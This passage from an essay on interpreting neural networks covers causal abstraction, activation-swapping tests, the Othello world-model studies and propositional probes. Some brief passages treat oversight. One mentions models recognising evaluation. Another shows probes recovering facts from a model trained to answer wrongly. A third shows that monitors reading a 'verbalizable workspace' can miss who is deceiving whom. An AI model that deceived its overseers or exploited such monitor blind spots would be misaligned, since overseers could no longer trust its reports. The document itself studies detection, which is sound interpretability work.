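The engineers who looked inside the umbrella agent found a stored 0.8 and could see what the agent did with it. This is harder to do with real networks. Before anyone can argue about whether a stored number is a credence, someone has to show that the network stores such a number and find out which calculations use it.

The raw record of a network's computation is much easier to get than its algorithm. The raw record consists of the network's weights and its activations on each input, and anyone with the network's files can read it. The algorithm is the simpler procedure that the network's arithmetic implements, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". No file contains the algorithm, so researchers have to infer it.

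### What the raw record leaves open

A researcher with the raw record can find out exactly what would happen if any number in the network were different. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes a small example, a network that takes two true-or-false inputs. When the inputs are false and true, two units in the middle have activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which counts as false because it is below zero. Setting the first unit to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true.

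Neuroscientists have far less access to brains than researchers have to neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that many authors have argued that even unlimited access to a brain would leave us far from understanding thought. Experience with neural networks so far supports their argument. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* finds it something of a paradox that one can trace every operation a network performs and still not know whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

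Chalmers writes that we can have "near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system". This is right if the algorithm is the network's enormous list of multiplications and additions, but much too optimistic if it is something a person could follow.

Even with the raw record, an interpreter has no general method for predicting whether a computation will ever stop, because of the halting problem. This matters more for an AI agent that keeps notes in files and works until it decides to stop than for a model producing a single token. But an interpreter can still run the agent for a week and watch, so in practice this limit causes far less trouble than the difficulty of finding the algorithm.

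### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others, and guesses where in the network each variable is. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. If they agree under every such change, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly describes the network's causes and effects.

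Suppose a network adds three numbers and never makes a mistake. It might add the first two and then the third, or start with the last two. Its answers are the same either way, so the researcher has to look inside the network to find out which it does.

The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on a source input, (4, 5, 9). The researcher then runs the base input again, but replaces the activations at the place thought to hold the partial sum with those from the source run, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If that place holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now contains 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base input's 3 gives 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, it now contains 5 + 9 = 14, and adding the base input's 1 gives 15.

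The choice of numbers matters. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source input (4, 5, 6), which cannot tell the two orders apart, because 4 + 5 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 6 are both 12. For a base (*x*, *y*, *z*) and a source (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′), the two predictions are *x*′ + *y*′ + *z* and *x* + *y*′ + *z*′. These are equal whenever *x*′ − *x* = *z*′ − *z*. The source (4, 5, 9) avoids this problem, but it has others, as the predicted outputs for the base (1, 2, 3) show:

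| What the swapped place holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Second number | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Third number | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| First and second | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| First and third | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Second and third | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 18 | 13 |

With the source (4, 5, 9), an output of 12 could also mean that the place holds only the third number. The source (2, 4, 7) gives a different output for every row. But even with this source, a place that holds the first two numbers, not yet added, will give the same output as a place that holds their sum. To tell these apart, the researcher can try to swap the first number at that place without changing the second. If that works, the network still has the two numbers separately there.

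With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so a computer could try them all. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample of pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A network can get every ordinary question right and still score badly on this measure.

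The test can also reveal differences between networks. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network built on BERT, a Google language model, got 88% right, and swaps showed that it partly followed an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no sign of that algorithm.

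### Variables that no neuron holds

In the adding example, the partial sum had its own location, but variables in trained networks seldom do. Suppose two neurons have activations *a* and *b*, and the network uses *a* + *b* for one variable and *a* − *b* for another. Neither neuron alone holds either variable, so copying one neuron's activation from another run would change both variables. To change only one, the researcher has to first rotate the axes so that one measures the sum and the other the difference, and then replace the value along just one axis with its value from the other run.

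Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically by adjusting the rotation until swaps have the effects that the proposed algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe its use on a network that classifies two pairs of objects as alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm is to check each pair and then compare the results. A rotation revealed this algorithm, although no grouping of the neurons fitted it. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used a similar search on Meta's language model Llama and concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months.

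Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with twelve layers. They trained it until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each layer for the separate numbers, each of the three possible partial sums, and the total.

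Up to layer 4 of GPT-2, researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not begun to add. By layer 11, it had only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted all the inputs, so there is no clean answer to which two numbers the model adds first. The sum of the first two fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it is processing the second.

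The hypothesis that the model holds all three numbers' contribution in one place scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the model had not added anything. This is the problem from the last row of the table, where swapping everything that matters always produces the source's answer, whatever the model has computed. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial, and its result shows that a perfect score is not enough to establish that the model has done the computation.

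Imperfect scores are also hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps come out as predicted, the proposed algorithm may be mostly right or quite misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a network may follow different algorithms on different inputs. They tested this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, where no single hypothesis fitted perfectly on more than about half of the inputs. Combining hypotheses raised this to 75% in one case and 88% in another. However, with enough special cases, such a description becomes a list of what the network does on each input.

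Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that fits an algorithm on every input except one. We could say that the network follows the algorithm but makes a mistake, or that it perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm with the exception built in. Strictly, their theory favours the second description, but they think the first may explain more if, say, the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. An interpreter who wants to credit a network with false beliefs has to be able to defend the first description, because under the second the network never makes a mistake.

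### When several algorithms fit

So far the difficulty has been finding one algorithm that fits, but there might also be too many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. They trained the networks to compute simple logical functions such as "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

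Different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answers yes if at least one is true but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and answers yes in either case.

Méloux and colleagues examined one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each, using two strategies that researchers use on larger models. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in all. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the swap test gave a perfect score. They found 159 matches, including some for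 each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search from algorithms, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might run the algorithm in both places. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. When they trained networks of a fixed size on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. Language models have far more tasks than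 these networks but also far more units, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Méloux and colleagues found one sign that the problem isn't confined to logic gates. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. That network is still very small compared with a chatbot's, and they accept that their results may not carry over to larger networks. But they argue that if the results don't, someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

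Whether it matters that two different algorithms can explain the same network depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants only to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that works. The choice matters more to an interpreter, because only one of the two XOR algorithms includes an intermediate step in which the network represents that at least one input is true. If such intermediate states are candidates for belief, some of the indeterminacy of attitudes is already present in the computational facts.

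Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation in their experiments by preferring the simplest algorithm. They also doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

### When every algorithm fits

The swap test depends on how freely researchers may choose what to swap. Limiting swaps to single neurons was too strict, so researchers allowed rotations. These are still simple mappings, because they can only add up activations in fixed proportions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, given some mild assumptions.

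The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose the activations in some layer still determine the three input numbers. A complicated enough mapping can recover the numbers from the activations, add whichever two the hypothesis requires, and label the result "partial sum". When a researcher changes this partial sum, the mapping has to turn the change back into activations. If every possible answer has some pattern of activations that would produce it, the mapping can always select a pattern that produces the predicted answer. The hypothesis then passes the test, even though the mapping has done the addition that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

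The proof requires that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some set of activations. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network gets the task right. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

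They then tried this on several tasks. One used short stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't doing the giving. They tested whether it fitted language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. But with a complicated mapping, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size when their weights were still random, before any training.

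Sutter and colleagues measured this on examples not used to train the mapping, so the mapping had not just memorised its answers. With rotations alone, the fit was nearly perfect only once the largest model was fully trained. This suggests that the simpler mappings captured something the model had learned.

Sutter and colleagues tried one algorithm that none of their mappings fitted well. In the task with two pairs of objects, this algorithm just copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step. It scored about 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because even the complicated mappings were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard are somewhat reassured by how hard it was to find the mappings that the theorem guarantees. They were hard to find for this algorithm, but much less so for the others, which the complicated mappings fitted well.

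The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost anything computes. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label its state at nine o'clock "the input is 1, 2, 3", its state at ten "the partial sum is 3" and its state at eleven "the answer is 6", then on this view the rock has added 1, 2 and 3.

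Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such a mapping has too little structure. A computation has several components that affect one another. To implement it, a physical system must have parts that correspond to those components, and the parts must affect one another as the computation's rules specify, including in cases that never come up. The rock doesn't implement the computation because nothing in it would have happened differently if the numbers had been 4, 5 and 9.

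The reply succeeds against the rock example, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not change that, because it covers only networks that already perform the task. But the theorem does show that requiring the right causes and effects is not enough, since for any algorithm there are mappings that correctly predict the result of every swap the test allows. Chalmers could require the matching parts to be separate groups of neurons, which would exclude these mappings but also the rotations that researchers need to find algorithms in trained networks. A workable rule has to exclude the mappings and allow the rotations, so it needs an assumption about how networks store information.

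Most researchers assume that networks store the variables they use in a way that rotations can find. There is evidence for this, but also for exceptions. For instance, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store the symbols in layers, like an onion, and encode each symbol's position in the size of the activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no proven case in a large language model where finding a variable that the model uses requires a mapping more complicated than a rotation.

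Geiger, Harding and Icard's own solution is to let almost any mapping count as implementation, but to deny that every implementation is explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the system will do on new kinds of input. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs match when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. If the child checks each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for arrows pointing up and down. A mapping tailored to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite work on language models in which variables located with simple mappings helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when, for example, a price was in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

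I find this the most useful of the proposed tests because an over-complicated mapping can fail it. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

### How far complete accounts have come

For some years, researchers aimed to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable components, with tools such as sparse autoencoders, and describing how the components work together. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal.

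In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and would measure progress with practical tests. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is much closer to a belief than to a circuit.

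Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change in priorities, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team formerly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it has come to favour work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better than seeking a complete account, which has proved difficult.

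Difficulty was only part of the reason. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. There have also been more incidents, and Lindsey observes that investigating them often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The teams have therefore given up on completeness, at least for now, but have become more interested in the kind of question computational interpretation is supposed to answer.

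### How much of the algorithm an interpreter needs

Attributing an attitude to a system usually doesn't require knowing its full algorithm. To interpret the thermostat, we needed to know its two stored numbers, what made them change, and the rule that compared them, but not how the circuit turned resistance into a number. Chalmers adds that a network can have propositional attitudes even if its design gives belief and desire no special role, so an interpreter need not look for an overall algorithm with a separate component for each.

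*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a more limited test, called mediation analysis, of whether a chosen set of neurons carries the whole effect of a change in input on the output. This amounts to testing an algorithm with only three variables in a row: the input, the chosen neurons and the output. A researcher might use this test to find the neurons through which a user's nut allergy affects the recipes a chatbot suggests, without knowing how the chatbot composes a recipe.

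Which part of the computation matters depends on the attitude in question. For the umbrella agent, engineers would have to trace the stored 0.8 forwards to see whether it also feeds the agent's predictions about wet streets, but they wouldn't need to explain anything else about the agent.

Showing that an attitude is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. A researcher who finds a state that works like a goal can describe that state and test it. To show that a system has no goal of deceiving its users, the researcher has to rule out every place where such a goal might be. Even the XOR network, with only six hidden units, had 159 places where one of two simple algorithms fitted perfectly. A search of a large model that stops at the first likely place could easily miss another.

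Disagreement between algorithms also matters less when they agree about the state in question. On every reasonable account, the adding network takes in 1, 2 and 3 and arrives at 6. The accounts differ only about the partial sum. So an interpreter can say that the network represents the total as 6 without settling whether it ever represented 1 and 2 as making 3.

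## From internal states to propositions

The computational facts about the adding network are its numbers and how they affect one another. These facts don't include what any of the numbers is about, so saying that the network represents the total as 6 goes beyond them. To make that claim, an interpreter needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Philosophers call this subject psychosemantics, after Jerry Fodor's 1987 book of that name.

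Chalmers explains psychosemantics by analogy with language. We can ask what "+" means, which is addition, and why it means that, which has to do with how people use the sign. Similarly, a neuron in the visual system may represent edges, perhaps because edges make it fire. Computational interpretation depends on answers to the "why" question, because they give conditions we can check in a network. Chalmers grants that nobody has a complete theory that answers this question, but he expects partial ones for particular systems or attitudes.

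### Information and use

Most psychosemantic theories rely on a principle about information, a principle about use, or both. Under the information principle, a state represents what it carries information about, meaning what it correlates with in the relevant conditions. Under the use principle, a state represents something if the state drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

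An interpreter of the electronic thermostat needs both principles. Information is enough to connect its stored 60 with the room's temperature. Its stored 70 correlates only with the dial's setting, so the interpreter has to connect it with the room's temperature through its use.

Theories of content specify these principles differently. Suppose a network controls a cat flap. One of its states becomes active when the camera shows a cat, and the flap then opens.

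On an informational theory, such as Fred Dretske's, the state represents what it correlates with in present conditions. This leaves no room for error, which is a problem because a representation, unlike information, can be false (*Is there a future for AI without representation?*, 2025). If foxes also activate the state, it correlates perfectly with there being a cat or a fox outside, so the theory counts the state as correct even when a fox activates it.

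On a causal theory such as Fodor's, an internal state represents whatever normally causes it. But a cat causes a pattern of light on a camera lens, the light causes a pattern of pixels, and the pixels cause the state. All of these are normal causes, so the theory must explain why the state represents the cat rather than the pixels. This is even harder to explain for a language model, because the outside world affects it only through text.

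Teleological theories, such as those of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, hold that a state's content depends on what evolution or training selected the state to do. They allow for error, since a state that training selected for detecting cats is wrong when a fox activates it. But selection may not settle the content. If every cat in the training pictures belonged to one family, the state might represent cats in general or only that family's cats, and would have done equally well in training either way.

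On an inferential theory, the state represents cats because of the conclusions the system draws from it, for example that there is an animal outside and that it isn't a dog. If every inference helps determine what the state represents, a network that learns one more fact about cats no longer represents quite what it did before. If only some do, we need a way to pick them out.

According to interpretivist theories, the state has whatever content the best interpretation of the whole system's behaviour assigns to it. But behaviour alone can fail to single out one interpretation, as with the umbrella agent, whose bets fitted two interpretations equally well.

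Chalmers places informational, causal and teleological theories under the information principle, and inferential and interpretivist theories under the use principle. The two groups overlap, since some teleological theories, including Millikan's, stress what later parts of the system do with a state. He reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for those, but often leaves the content indeterminate. Philosophers therefore increasingly combine the two.

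### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned these ideas into tests for language models. Suppose BERT is classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it means for BERT to represent a word as a verb.

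Harding divides a network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into activations, and the downstream part turns those activations into an output. The activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet these conditions:

| Condition | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe to read the property |
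| Use | The network uses that information to do its task | Erase the information, leave the rest alone, and see whether performance falls |
| Misrepresentation | The activations could be wrong about the property for some input | Correct the activations where they seem wrong, and see whether the output improves |

A probe might show that BERT's activations for "waltzes" encode *verb*. If a researcher edits the activations to encode *noun* instead and BERT then accepts the sentence, the suggested explanation is probably right. If BERT still rejects the sentence, either the error lies elsewhere or the probe has found information that BERT doesn't use.

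A probe by itself tests only Information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that a state can have high mutual information with a variable (knowing one tells you a lot about the other) without representing it. To represent the variable, the state must also affect later processing in a way that depends on what the state is about.

Testing Use requires an intervention, and the result may depend on the task. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, told a small language model to sort coloured objects by giving blue and green ones to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. One intervention always changed the colour the model reported but never changed the person it chose. Another always changed the person, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. After the first intervention, someone who tested only the model's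 reports might conclude that it now represented a blue cup as red, while someone who tested only its sorting would conclude that it still represented the cup as blue. The two effects were less separate in a second model, where the intervention on reports also changed the person 49% of the time.

Harding's conditions are relative to a task, so they allow both conclusions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account of representation should avoid this relativity. Such an account would be simpler, but an interpreter who ignored the task would have to call one of the two results a mistake, and it isn't obvious which.

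Harding includes Misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it leads the downstream part to process an input as though the input had a property it lacks. This can happen because the upstream part malfunctions or because the input is unlike anything in training. Geiger and colleagues give the example of the network that judges whether two pairs match. If the network treats two different faces in one pair as the same, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them, and this may help explain its wrong answer.

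*Representation in large language models* rejects this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Chalmers is closer to Harding, but he treats the possibility of error as a test for a theory of content rather than as something that helps determine what a state represents. An interpreter looking for beliefs can hardly do without some form of the condition, because a state that could never be wrong would not be much like a belief.

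### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in transcripts of games. Each transcript listed only the squares played, such as F4, in order. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

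After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it. A model trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

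Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up activations in fixed proportions, misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, misclassified as few as 1.7%. On a model with random weights, the nonlinear probes misclassified at least 25%, so most of their success depended on what the model had learned.

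This established Information. To test Use, the researchers left the transcript unchanged and altered the model's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black on E6. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original colour from unaltered activations.

The changed board has its own set of legal moves. If there were five, the researchers took the model's top five predictions and counted the legal moves left out and the illegal ones included. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no games leading to such boards, so the model can't have memorized which moves followed them.

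The experiment comes close to showing Misrepresentation too. After the intervention, the activations encoded a black disc on E6, although the disc was white, and the model predicted moves that would have been legal if it were black. This is what Harding means by an incorrect representation, but the researchers created it deliberately. To explain one of the model's own mistakes, they would need to find an illegal prediction, correct the square that the activations encode wrongly, and check whether the model then predicts a legal move.

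### Why "mine or yours" worked better

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether an Othello disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75% on the same model.

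The code suits the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, finding the legal moves requires knowing only which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The rules treat the two colours alike, so a model that uses this code can apply the same procedure on every turn.

Some algebra shows why linear probes for colour do so badly. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, so its colour depends on the product *mt*. If the model stores *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum:

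score = *am* + *bt* + *k*

To detect colour, the probe must give every black disc a positive score and every white disc a negative one. The scores for the two black cases are *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k*, which add up to 2*k*. The scores for the two white cases are *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k*, which also add up to 2*k*. Since 2*k* would have to be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works.

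A linear probe can still recognise empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time, which is the accuracy Nanda and colleagues found.

The nonlinear probes could use multiplication to work out the colours from *m* and *t*. This is a mild version of the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised, in which a complicated mapping does some of the calculation that a researcher attributes to the network. The probes gave the correct colours, but their success was misleading about the form in which the model stored them.

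The better code also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding a different vector "erased" a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

It also changes what an interpreter should say the model represents. Chalmers describes the model as having attitudes about where the black and white tiles are. The later results favour a different proposition, such as that the disc on E4 belongs to the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can infer either proposition from the other, so Information hardly distinguishes them, but Use does, because the model's predictions respond to a simple change in ownership. "Mine" is only the researchers' label, since the model predicts both players' moves and has no side of its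 own.

Even in this small model, the board representation explains only part of how it predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the board representation late in the game changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model was still using it.

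More recently, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven language models and found that they too learned the layout of the board. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the design of one small network. How far it extends to ordinary text is less clear. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on descriptions of seven boxes whose contents changed. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, the activations at the last token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. Such a model may compute what is in a box only when that information is needed, in which case there is no complete list of propositions to read at any one moment.

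### From concepts to propositions

An Othello board has 64 squares, so researchers knew in advance what to look for in the network. Nobody has a similar list for a chatbot, but sparse autoencoders find features without one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in another network's activations and learns to reproduce them. Between its input and output is a very wide layer in which only a few units can be active at once, which encourages each unit to stand for one recognisable thing.

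Chalmers discusses a 2024 study that used this method on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. These results are evidence of both Information and Use, although other bridges could also activate the unit.

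Some units don't correspond to concepts. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, but it may indicate how the model is behaving rather than anything the model represents. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept.

The more basic problem is that a list of active units, like any list of concepts, is the same for "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry". Having a unit for each proposition would solve this, but there are far too many propositions. With 50 names and 50 countries, there are 100 concepts to find but 2,500 propositions about who lives where.

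Earlier probes tested whole propositions one at a time. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used small text worlds, in which a proposition might be that a key is in a chest. Someone had to supply each candidate proposition. The method then put it into English, encoded it with a language model, and used a classifier to judge whether it was true in the world the text described.

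### Propositional probes, step by step

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built propositions out of concepts instead. Their example is the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." They used Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

The first step is a name probe. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each name on a fixed list, then subtracted the average over all the names to get a direction characteristic of that name. The probe compares the activations at each token with these directions and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is good enough. Here it finds "Alice" and "Bob".

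A country probe works the same way and finds "Laos" and "Peru". Feng and colleagues also trained probes for occupations and foods. At this stage they had only a list of concepts, much like the output of a sparse autoencoder.

The next step is to work out which concepts go together. Earlier research by Feng and Steinhardt had found that the activations for a word contain a part for the word itself and a part that links it to other words. Roughly,

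activations for "Alice" = *Alice* + link 1
activations for "Laos" = *Laos* + link 1
activations for "Bob" = *Bob* + link 2
activations for "Peru" = *Peru* + link 2

The links lie in a small part of the activation space called the binding subspace. The two versions of link 1 needn't be identical, but they match under a suitable measure of similarity. As a simple example, suppose link 1 is (1, 0) and link 2 is (0, 1). Multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results gives 1 for Alice and Laos, but 0 for Alice and Peru.

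To find the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues first removed the difference between the links by moving both to their midpoint. When asked which country Alice lived in, the model then gave each country a probability of about 0.5. They next calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country, made together, would restore the right answer. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough to capture the links. When they swapped two people's activations in those dimensions alone, the model answered as though the two people had swapped countries.

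In the last step, a simple procedure pairs each country with the name whose link matches it best. This gives the propositions LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

The method thus combines both principles. The name and country probes rely on information, because the researchers trained them on texts they knew contained those words. The binding subspace relies on use, because the researchers found it by its effect on the model's answers.

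### How well the probes worked

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, making six propositions per text. They tested the probes on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also asked the model questions about each text. The table gives the share of texts with all six propositions right, then an overlap score. This score is the number of correct propositions divided by the number that appear in either the answer or the truth. An answer with five right and one wrong scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

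| Text | All six right, asking | All six right, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
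| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

This depended on the binding subspace. When the researchers replaced it with a random one, the overlap on simple sentences fell to 0.33. Finding every name and attribute but pairing half of them wrongly gives the same score, since three right pairs and three wrong ones give an overlap of 3/9.

The probes are most useful where the model's answers are unreliable. The last row shows a model trained to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. None of its answers was right, but the probes still recovered most of the facts. The rows with the instruction to answer the opposite are less surprising, because a model has to keep track of the truth to say the opposite.

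Another test used texts that stated the sex of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The probes were less biased than the model's answers, but still biased. This suggests that stereotypes affect how the model links people to facts, as well as how it answers. In such cases a probe could reproduce the model's error, which an interpreter should want if the aim is to find out what the model represents rather than what the text says.

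The method can only identify values that the researchers chose in advance, between 14 and 60 for each category. When a text mentioned three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. The probes also do not detect the verb. The procedure treats any country linked to a person as the place where that person lives, so it cannot represent that Bob fled Peru or has never been there.

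It also can't show who did what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three newer models, using sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences varied in grammar and word order so that position alone would not reveal who had acted. A linear probe on the full activations at the end of a sentence could tell the two roles apart about 98% of the time.

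Dawlah and colleagues were mainly interested in a "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the activations that other researchers had proposed monitoring because it translates readily into words. The probe was right only 57% to 59% of the time when it read the workspace, against 50% for guessing, and did slightly better on random parts of the activations of the same size. A monitor that read only the workspace could therefore list *model*, *user* and *deceive* without showing who was deceiving whom.

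The 98% figure is limited, because a probe trained on two pairs of people did worse than chance on a third pair when it read the end of the sentence. The information about roles is present in that position, but the researchers had not found a general code for it there. The workspace also sometimes matters for roles. In one of the three models, removing the workspace's ten most active directions from the activations for a person cut the model's accuracy about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect.

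### Believed, wanted or merely supposed

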